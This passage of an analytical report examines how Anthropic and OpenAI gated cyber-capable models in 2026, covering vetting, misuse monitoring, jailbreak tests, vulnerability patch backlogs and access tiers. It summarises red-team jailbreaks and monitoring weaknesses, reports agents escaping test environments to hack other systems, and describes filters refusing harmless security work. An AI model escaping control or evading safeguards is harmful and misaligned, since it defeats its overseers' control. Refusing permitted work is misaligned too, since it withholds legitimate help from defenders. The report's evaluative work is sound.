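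Failures are also not independent. Many approved users may rely on the same supplier, so a break-in at that supplier could expose all of them at once. This makes a year without any failure more likely than the formula predicts, but years with failures have more of them on average.

### What monitoring and revocation change

Monitoring can shorten the time an intruder has, though it does not prevent the intruder from getting into an account. Suppose again that the yearly risk is 1%. If each intruder keeps access for 21 days, about as long as the attacker with the stolen key did, intruders would have an average of 10.5 days of use a year in the programme of 50 and 630 days in the programme of 3,000. If the company cuts off every intruder after one day, those totals fall to half a day and 30 days.

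So quick revocation matters a great deal, but OpenAI would have to be much quicker than Anthropic to reach the same total. To bring the total for 3,000 participants down to 10.5 days, it would have to stop each intruder within about eight hours. An attacker can do a lot in that time. The stolen keys that Antipov described were used to make half a million requests in eight hours. In one of the ShinyHunters break-ins, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

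However, a day of access was worth more to an attacker in Glasswing than in TAC. In April, a stolen Glasswing login gave an attacker the strongest model for writing exploits, while a stolen TAC account mostly gave fewer refusals from a model that anyone could use. With 21-day cut-offs, OpenAI's programme is more dangerous unless a day with Mythos Preview is worth at least 60 times as much to an attacker as a day with a TAC account. It might well be worth that much to a skilled attacker who could get past the public model's refusals without a TAC account. OpenAI also gave its most permissive model to only a few hundred users at first, which puts that model closer to the middle row of the table.

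OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains how the company watches for misuse of the general model. A fast filter decides whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model reasons about the content, classifies the activity and blocks high-risk answers. Accounts that set off enough warnings go to automated review and sometimes to a person. OpenAI can then restrict the account, suggest that the user apply for TAC, or ban the user. A business that serves many customers through one account can label each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can block one customer without cutting off the rest.

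Monitoring works best when misuse looks different from ordinary use. Misuse of GPT-5.5-Cyber often won't look different, because penetration testers and intruders may send the same requests.

Monitoring can catch attackers too late to prevent harm. Anthropic disrupted a Russian espionage operation that had used its ordinary Claude models against more than 20 organisations, but only after the spies had taken hundreds of gigabytes of data. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models through August, which is encouraging but limited evidence. Only approved organisations could use the Mythos models, and Fable 5 had been public only since June, with safeguards that blocked much security work. Attackers were also succeeding with older models, so they may have had less reason to try the new ones. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

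The companies share what they find partly through ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. In a separate study of misuse, Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to the catalogue but found no entries for the behaviour that set the most dangerous users apart, such as letting an AI run an attack on its own. Companies that use the catalogue to exchange warnings could therefore leave out this behaviour.

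Vetting customers also does nothing to control the developers' own agents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), agents at both companies have left test environments and broken into other systems, and California accuses OpenAI of losing control of its agents over 80 times.

### Tests of the public models' safeguards

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, one that works across most forbidden requests. It worked on every malicious security request that OpenAI had given them, including multi-step requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that its launch version blocked every serious jailbreak that other outside testers had found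 and verified.

Fable 5 did better. Its safeguards stopped all offensive tasks when nobody tried to evade them. When an automated system did try, it succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. The tasks were mostly simple ones, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen the system succeed on more realistic tasks. Outside testers got further:

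| Tester | What they tested | Effort | Universal jailbreak | What else they achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GPT-5.5 before release | 6 hours | Yes | – |
| Public bug bounty | Fable 5's safeguards | About 1,000 hours | No | Two jailbreaks, each for a single simpler task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5's safeguards | 2,000 submissions | No | Nothing |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | 20 hours | No | Failed to create ransomware |
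| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with an early version of the safeguards | 5 days | No | Exploited one Firefox flaw |
| AISI | Fable 5 as released | About 2 days | Not a complete one | Answers to single requests within hours, later some malicious actions in several steps |

AISI did not get Fable 5 to complete a long attack. It warned that it had little time for testing and was still adapting its methods, and that nobody should compare Fable 5 with other models by how long its attempts took. The table therefore does not show that Fable 5's safeguards are, say, eight times as strong as GPT-5.5's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak. Three days later, in its reply to the suspension, the company wrote accurately that no tester had found one, but did not mention AISI's progress.

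Anthropic does not expect safeguards to hold forever. It wants to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can spot attackers before they do much with them. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks called such protections "speed bumps rather than barricades" and doubted that they would stop attackers with plenty of time and money.

The tests may exaggerate the danger, because a real attacker would risk a ban with every failed attempt and the testers presumably did not. But attackers can buy replacement accounts and keep trying for months. OpenAI claimed in April that its safeguards were good enough for broad release, which looks doubtful where skilled attackers are concerned, at least for the version that AISI broke. The safeguards were probably much more effective against beginners, who could do the most new harm with such a model.

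### Whether the June jailbreak added any capability

In June, Amazon's researchers reported a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that attackers gained nothing from this. When it gave the same problems to weaker models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

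This is convincing for the results in Amazon's report, because an attacker who can get the same code from Haiku has no need to trick Fable 5. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and covered only the flaws in the report. A jailbreak that people have tried on easy problems might also work on hard ones. To rule that out, somebody would have to use it to look for flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

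Anthropic's account also changed slightly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities and compared the work to everyday code review. Anthropic acknowledged the exploit demonstration on June 30. In its later list of what Fable 5 should refuse, it classed exploit development as high-risk. By that standard, the safeguards failed to stop something they were meant to stop, even if the failure was harmless.

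The list came with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic was developing with Glasswing partners, including Amazon. A jailbreak's rating depends on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds no capability gets an overall rating of zero. On Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would get that rating.

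Under this rule, the rating depends on what other models can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find it first would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw. So as open-weight models improve, an old jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes less important.

An agreed scale would at least help people argue about the same thing. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

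### Refusals of honest work

Anthropic made Fable 5 hard to misuse partly by setting its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that they would catch more of the harmful ones. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, complained that the model rejected anything even "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post. Another security veteran, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding as a harmless activity, so this was a mistake by the company's standards.

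Anthropic said the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A security worker can learn very little from that overall rate. If security made up 2% of all sessions, the safeguards could block every one of them and the rate could still be under 5%. When a filter blocks Fable 5, users get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. That is much better than no answer, but defenders who wanted the stronger model's help don't get it.

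Some refusals were deliberate. Anthropic blocked penetration testing and other work that imitates an attack until it had a better way to limit such work to people it trusted. OpenAI's TAC is one such way. It lets approved defenders avoid many of these refusals, but an impostor who passes the checks avoids them too.

### Records of unpatched flaws

To find misuse that filters miss, a company has to keep records. Anthropic requires all business customers' traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar strength to be stored for 30 days, even when customers use the models through another company's cloud. It needs the records to recognise attacks spread over many requests and to identify mistaken refusals. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Anthropic admitted that the rule had "real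 costs for us with customers".

OpenAI's most trusted users may likewise have to give up zero data retention. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* suggested this could rule out the model for teams that protect sensitive or classified systems. Maor made a similar point about Anthropic's rule and advised regulated businesses to check what the company keeps before using the models for sensitive work.

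The records are also worth stealing. The Next Web pointed out that anyone who broke into OpenAI's logs would have a guide to unpatched vulnerabilities at every organisation in the programme. Anthropic deletes its records after 30 days, but this helps only partly, because many of the flaws in a month's records would still be within the 135-day disclosure period and might have no patch. OpenAI's logs would expose more organisations, but Glasswing's might do more damage, since they could describe flaws in browsers and operating systems that billions of people use.

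Keeping records for a shorter time would leave less to steal but would also make slow attacks harder to reconstruct. The attacker with the stolen key was active for about three weeks, so a company that kept only one week of records could not have traced the activity to its start. Since November, a defender who cannot accept these risks has been able to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers, where no AI company sees the requests. That requires expensive hardware, and some government agencies would probably refuse to use a Chinese model.

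## Whether finding more flaws gets them fixed

Anthropic and OpenAI both expected that giving defenders better models would make their systems safer. That requires people to check what a model finds, write patches and install them. By November 2026 Anthropic had reported about 5,000 suspected flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for one in eight. Companies that searched their own code seem to have fixed what they found much faster.

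### From a candidate to an installed patch

A model's finding starts as a candidate, a crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked. A person then has to reproduce it and confirm that it is a real vulnerability. Someone reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write and release a patch. Finally, everyone who uses the software has to install the patch.

Anthropic publishes counts for most of these stages in open-source software. The May figures below come from Anthropic's first update on Glasswing and from a message on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard. Anthropic attributed the May findings to Mythos Preview, but the November counts also cover other Claude models.

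| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (rated high or critical only) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (rated high or critical only) | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Reviewers had reached only 17% of the candidates by November. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of people to validate findings. The outside security firms that Anthropic hired confirmed 94% of what they examined, but fewer than a third of the confirmed findings had reached maintainers as reviewed reports.

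Some of the other 4,147 flaws never needed a report, because Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. Anthropic also says it holds back some confirmed flaws for lack of capacity, and it considers how many reports a project already has before sending more.

Between May 22 and November 2, Anthropic's count of reports grew by about 150 a week, while its count of patches grew by about 23 a week. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to fix everything already reported to them. They won't patch all of it, since many of the unreviewed reports will turn out to be wrong or trivial, but someone still has to review each one.

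GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, did more of the sorting themselves. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

### Why VulnCheck counts fewer fixes

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, gave a much bleaker count on November 9. Garrity used Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Only 217 findings were marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not fixed, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

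Those two numbers add up to 5,083, four short of Anthropic's total of 5,087 reports. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, pointed out that the disagreement is over fixes, because the dashboard counts 629 patches.

The ledger is probably just slower. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry does not name the project until the finding's disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch. Garrity was able to sort all the fixes he counted in September by project, so their entries apparently all named the project. If the ledger marks a finding as fixed only when it names the project, a patch from October would still have looked like an unanswered report in early November.

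This changes the trend as well as the total. Garrity wrote that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since September. But he had noted in an earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), that the dashboard then showed 421 patches. The increase from 421 to 629 is 208 patches, about 14 times as many as he reported.

Dividing 217 by 37,966 also makes little sense, because the 37,966 are mostly unchecked suspicions of every severity, while the 217 are fixes whose details Anthropic has published. Poireault's article uses that division to show that under 0.5% of the findings had been fixed, though the result is actually 0.57%. Even 629 divided by 5,087 is only a rough guide, because more than half of the reports had no human review and many were recent.

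Duplicates also jumped from two to more than 1,600. Garrity took this as proof of his warning that other people would find the flaws while Anthropic held them back, but he probably misread the figure, because Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of its own. A finding that matches a known issue is one of several kinds it labels "withdrawn". Anthropic said it had already reported many of the duplicates, so some maintainers presumably had to read about the same flaw more than once. Garrity also noticed 18 findings that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them, which are better evidence for his warning.

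His severity figures are more damaging. Where the ledger gave both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's outside firms had found a similar problem in May, agreeing with only 62% of the model's high and critical ratings. The 198 reports that Carlini and colleagues described in April had given a much better impression of the model's judgement. A maintainer with 20 reports marked urgent can't tell from the labels which to open first.

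KIberblick noted that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and had an interest in a striking headline. Bruce Schneier (2026), who had no such interest, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that there was "something fishy about the data".

Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's questions when the article appeared on November 11. In May, it had given three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public, Anthropic was probably missing patches released without a public notice, and its reports were adding to the workload of already overstretched maintainers.

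The 90 days no longer explain much of the gap between findings and patches. By September, maintainers had had at least that long to deal with all 1,596 findings that Anthropic had reported by May 22, and the company knew of 421 patches. Even if all those patches fixed early findings, they covered only about a quarter of them.

### Flaws in the partners' own software

Neither the dashboard nor the ledger includes Glasswing's best-known result. On May 22 Anthropic announced that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and it repeated the figure on June 2. These were in the partners' own software, so the 629 open-source patches are not a share of the 10,000. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it without telling anyone.

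Neither announcement gives the number of the 10,000 flaws that partners fixed, but some examples are encouraging. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws that Mythos Preview helped it find for Firefox 150. A Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, but Anthropic didn't say how many Cloudflare had fixed.

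Anthropic did publish a count of fixes for a different product, Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests patches. In the three weeks after its launch, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is more than 20 times the number of open-source patches that Anthropic knew of on the same day, though the count does not separate serious flaws from minor ones. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies mostly fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

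Securing private code still takes a lot of work. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a security sprint in which more than 250 people found, checked and fixed flaws in the company's own systems. Few hospitals or town councils have 250 people who could do that.

### What a "contributed" fix means

OpenAI's main result from April was that Codex Security had contributed to fixes for over 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. The product first works out what a program does and where an attacker might reach it, according to SecurityWeek. It then looks for flaws, rates them and proposes patches.

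Codex Security could have "contributed" to a fix by pointing out a flaw that a developer repaired by hand, or by drafting the patch. Either way, someone removed a vulnerability, so counting fixes measures safety better than counting findings. But Codex Security may not have made the repair alone, and developers may have fixed the flaw without it.

At the product's launch, OpenAI reported nearly 800 critical and more than 10,000 high-severity issues from a month of testing. The 3,000 fixes can't be divided by these issues to get a repair rate, because the two counts cover different periods and probably different code. Comparing the 3,000 fixes with Glasswing's 629 would also be unfair to Anthropic, because Codex Security's paying customers could scan their own code. Its nearest Anthropic equivalent is Claude Security.

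By June OpenAI was putting more emphasis on repairs. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced a project with the security firm Trail of Bits, the company wrote, "Discovery alone does not protect users." SecurityWeek reported that security engineers use OpenAI's models to search open-source software for flaws, then check the findings, remove duplicates and develop patches before anything reaches the maintainers.

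Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the first week, in which dozens of its engineers found hundreds of bugs in open-source projects. They filed 51 issues (descriptions of problems) and 64 pull requests (proposed code changes). A pull request becomes a fix only when a maintainer accepts it, so the first week's pull requests could have produced at most 64 fixes. But a finished patch leaves a maintainer with much less to do than a description of a flaw does.

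### The maintainers' side

Maintainers already had too many bug reports before Glasswing began. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three a week and a less popular one about one a month. He said in March that some projects were getting hundreds at once, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Many of these reports came from people who had let an AI agent do the work and could not answer a maintainer's questions about the flaw.

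The maintainers of curl, Daniel Stenberg's data-transfer tool, had already ended its bug bounty. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* explains that the number of AI-generated reports had grown rapidly and that each took hours to check. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues. That saves the maintainers some private correspondence but lets attackers read about those flaws before there is a patch.

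The reports have improved. In July a contributor to the Openwall mailing list wrote that the "slop factor" was falling, though others in the discussion still found that AI reports were wordy and tended to exaggerate the danger. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling" but said that Anthropic's were as good as people's and sometimes better. Arapov added that an engineer can immediately verify a report that comes with a working exploit.

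In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a model's findings to maintainers without human review. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports a test of an early version. Penetration testers examined 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects. They judged 85 to be good enough to report, 11 to be real but duplicates, and one to be invalid.

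curl had a very different experience. By November 6 Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic, which at Robinson's old rate would have taken a popular project about four months. Of the 25 that curl's maintainers had judged, 19 were not vulnerabilities at all and six were of low severity.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The testers examined only findings that the scanner rated high or critical, and these came from many projects. Curl has already been searched so many times that it probably has few serious flaws left to find. Maintainers also apply a stricter standard. A security firm may confirm that a bug is real when the maintainer knows that nobody can exploit it, because an attacker could never reach the faulty code.

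OSS Scanner shortens Anthropic's queue by moving the checking to the maintainers. Projects have to opt in, can pause the reports, and face no 90-day deadline unless Anthropic later validates a finding. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those keeping up with verified reports, so it mostly helps the projects that need help least.

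Maintainers seem to fix a larger share of flaws when the reporter checks the findings first. KIberblick, which runs its own small search, claims that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects. It reported an average of eight flaws per project, close to Anthropic's 7.5, so the number of reports doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. KIberblick credits checking every finding and attaching a proof that the maintainer can reproduce. It may also have picked easier flaws or more responsive projects, and it has an interest in praising its own method.

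The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. An engineer wrote small programs to trigger each suspected flaw in software written in PHP, a language for building websites. The maintainers, only one of whom reacted badly, then decided whether each one was a security problem, an ordinary bug or a false alarm, and handled disclosure on their own schedule.

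The effect of Anthropic's $4 million in donations is harder to judge. Part of the money went to Alpha-Omega, which by May was working with Anthropic to help maintainers sort bug reports, but neither had published how many reports it had handled. Maintainers had also asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so that they had time to design patches, which it could do at no cost. The high- and critical-severity bugs the model found took two weeks to patch on average, presumably not counting those still unpatched.

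### The cost of installing so many patches

A company with enough paid engineers can avoid most of this backlog, but its customers have more fixes to install. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft bundles its fixes, so administrators don't install them one at a time, but every change to a program can break something that depends on it.

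If each fix had a one-in-1,000 chance of disrupting a particular organisation, 120 fixes would carry an 11% chance of at least one disruption, and 1,400 fixes would carry a 75% chance. Microsoft did not average more than about 120 fixes a month in any earlier year. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and no organisation uses all of Microsoft's products, so the real risk may be much lower. The risk still grows with the number of fixes unless the organisation tests more before installing them, which leaves it exposed for longer.

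In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA within a week. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). There was no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them, and Microsoft said its own did not stem from AI. Only the NSA's outage is therefore good evidence of harm from hurried patching. The NSA had been using Mythos Preview since at least April, so its outage was not due to a lack of access to strong models.

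The repair of PHP in October shows how much work a single emergency can take. Calif, one of the security firms in Patch the Planet, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to find a critical flaw in PHP. The security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and a second one. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post of October 21 describes two months of coordination, during which PHP's maintainers led the repairs and companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections for websites that had not yet installed the fixes.

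Word of the flaws leaked before everyone was ready, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the release, attackers had successfully attacked a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Defenders handled this case well, but they could not give two months of similar attention to each of the thousands of reports in Anthropic's ledger.

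### More finders or more people to fix

Another organisation searching open-source software with a strong model would now mostly add to the backlog of findings waiting to be checked and patched. It would often find what others had already found, as Calif and Wiz did with PHP. Stopping the search would still be a mistake, because attackers can look for the same flaws without a maintainer's permission. But Anthropic and OpenAI would probably improve open-source security more by paying people to check findings and write patches than by approving more people to search.

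Anthropic's best reason for starting with a few organisations was that securing a shared component can protect everyone who uses it, but finding a flaw in that component protects nobody until the flaw is patched. By June Anthropic had largely accepted this. It planned to shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. Many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches.

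The people who check and repair shared software have a good claim to the restricted models. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, as Arapov said, and Mythos Preview wrote exploits much better than the models on sale in April. Both companies could ask applicants how many of their past findings led to a released patch. That is a better test than an identity check of whether an applicant's access will help others, although it would shut out beginners.

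The case for wider access is stronger for private code, because a company's own developers can fix the flaws they find without waiting for a volunteer. The 2,100 repairs made with Opus 4.7 suggest that a public model is often enough for this, perhaps with fewer refusals, as at OpenAI's middle level of access.

A small hospital, by contrast, buys nearly all its software and has little code of its own to search. It would gain more from someone who can test and install updates quickly than from a permissive model.

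## How both companies' access rules changed by December 2026

By December 2026, security workers could apply online to both Anthropic and OpenAI for models with fewer safeguards, and both companies reserved the most dangerous kinds of work for approved organisations. Anthropic's rules had changed more, because in April it had picked its partners itself. Surprisingly, an independent researcher could now get more help with security work from Anthropic's newest models than from OpenAI's.

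### Anthropic's expansions in June and August

In late April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to Project Glasswing. On June 2, after several weeks of talks with US officials and others, Anthropic added about 150, in more than 15 countries. The objection seems to have delayed the expansion by about five weeks without making it smaller.

Anthropic also explained its choice better than it had in April. It wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code "could be catastrophic", and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It did not publish the individual estimates, so a company it turned down could not check them. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios, which a small water utility could hardly do.

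In the June 2 announcement, Anthropic wrote that it needed highly robust safeguards before it could offer such models to everyone, and that, as far as it knew, no developer had built them yet. It wanted the safeguards to be "both strong and precise enough". Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public a week later, had safeguards that were strong but imprecise.

On August 21 Anthropic offered defenders a way to get some of the benefit of Mythos 5 without using the model directly. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from users who can give a model their own instructions, and that someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less chance to steer it towards an attack. It therefore put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, its code-scanning product, for customers on its Enterprise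 plans, and began working with security companies to build the model into their products. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, which a person must approve, but they cannot ask Mythos for an exploit.

This works well for a hospital that buys a finished security product. It is less safe for scanning code, because a list of flaws is useful to attackers too. Anthropic wrote that Claude Security scans code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program into their own account, and Anthropic did not explain how it would detect that.

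Anthropic also set up the Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million for open-source security. That is almost nine times the $4 million it donated in April, but the new money is in credits, which pay for model use rather than maintainers' time. The fund favours repairs, supporting groups that patch existing flaws, automate scanning and patching, or rebuild software so that whole classes of attack no longer work.

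### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Until October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) had one level of access, which covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Members could get help with work that serves both attack and defence. Anthropic still blocked requests with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, even from members, according to Cycode, a security company that joined. On October 6 Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and added Mythos models to all of them. Its help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, gives the rules in force in December.

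| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, imitating known attackers | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
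| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | Also proof of skill and, for in-house teams, of permission to test | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late because of demand | None |

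Anthropic asks different red teams for different evidence. An in-house team must document its employer's security programme, for instance with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also confirm that somebody with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and show its skill through certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

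A testing firm can offer a single credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A CVE credit shows that the firm has found a real flaw, which an identity check can't show, though the flaw may be unpatched. Smaller firms without such a credential need, among other things, two certified testers and proof of recent client work.

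Applicants also have to attest to security controls. For Defense Access, they must replace API keys at least every seven days. This rule would have cut off the attackers in the ShinyHunters case, who used one stolen key for about three weeks, within a week. From December 15, Anthropic bans long-lived keys in this tier and requires a phishing-resistant login. The two upper tiers add background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic.

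Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also refuses any request in which the user states a malicious intent, though an attacker who has passed the checks would presumably not state it.

Anthropic normally keeps records of what CVP members do so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without Anthropic keeping records. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. This would reduce the danger of Anthropic holding a single large store of unpatched flaws, provided the customers protect their storage.

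The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure don't need this tier, because Defense Access covers ordinary defensive work. Yet Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access without reapplying, although many had joined to search their own code. A similar company applying today would probably get a lower tier, so the organisations Anthropic picked in the spring have kept an advantage.

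The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons the company might reject an applicant, including that a government could force the applicant to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. In October it aimed to answer every application within seven business days, but by December Defense applicants could expect an answer sooner and red teams were waiting longer. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and those who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait.

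### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On November 30 Anthropic slowed its releases again. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described several voluntary steps the company had taken while he campaigned for AI legislation. In one of them, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse filters, and the pause delayed some launches. He wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required.

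News reports confused the pause on releases with another decision. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was delaying a model's public release and giving its researchers six more weeks to strengthen the safeguards. The six-week delay was to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, as Rojas (2026) made clear in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and its existing models stayed on sale. The pause on releases depends on the filters and has no announced end date.

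In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei does not specify which kinds of misuse the filters failed to catch. Anthropic also has filters for biology, so the pause may not be mainly about hacking. Anthropic followed the same rule with Mythos Preview in April, but it now has a working programme for vetted defenders, so a pause on general release need not keep a new model from them.

### What OpenAI delivered on its April promises

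In April OpenAI promised to serve allied countries, government at every level and small defenders. It has since taken some action for each group, but its figures show little about how many in each group use its models.

By summer OpenAI was working with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions, according to SQ Magazine. This is a wider group than the Five Eyes countries it had started with. But working with a government can mean briefings or joint testing, so the list does not prove that defenders in those countries had access.

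OpenAI made its largest commitment to small defenders on September 3, under Daybreak, the name it now uses for its security programme. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, and aimed for defenders to use it within six months, by early March 2027. The sum is ten times the credits Anthropic announced for Glasswing. How much of it defenders had used by December is unknown.

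At the same time, OpenAI began a pilot for state and local governments with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which sends warnings and other help to thousands of public bodies, including water utilities, public hospitals and schools. A first group of public-sector and water-system defenders gets model access, guided training and hands-on help with checking findings and organising repairs. This suits small utilities better than access alone, because many have nobody free to act on what a model finds. OpenAI did not say how large the first group is.

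OpenAI had already responded to attacks on US water systems by offering the affected states and utilities technical assistance and up to $1 million in free credits. Their staff used the models to review code and settings and to develop patches while water service continued.

In September OpenAI counted thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces". One organisation can have several workspaces, so the number of organisations may be well below 2,000. OpenAI had still probably reached the target of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that it set in April. It named security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement among the users but did not state how many were hospitals, schools or towns. Utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia attended a meeting it held that week, but their attendance does not show that they had access.

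OpenAI also dealt with a conflict in its spring rules, which relied on security firms to reach small organisations but forbade them to build the restricted models into their products. The general ban remains, but companies that join OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program can now get approval to serve customers. OpenAI lists Accenture, IBM and KPMG among the members. Anthropic similarly lets a security firm in the CVP apply to use Claude for its clients if the firm's own staff run the model and review everything the client receives.

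### OpenAI's access levels for its newest models

On August 10 OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work and is open to individuals. Daybreak Red is for offensive testing and gives access to special Cyber models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates.

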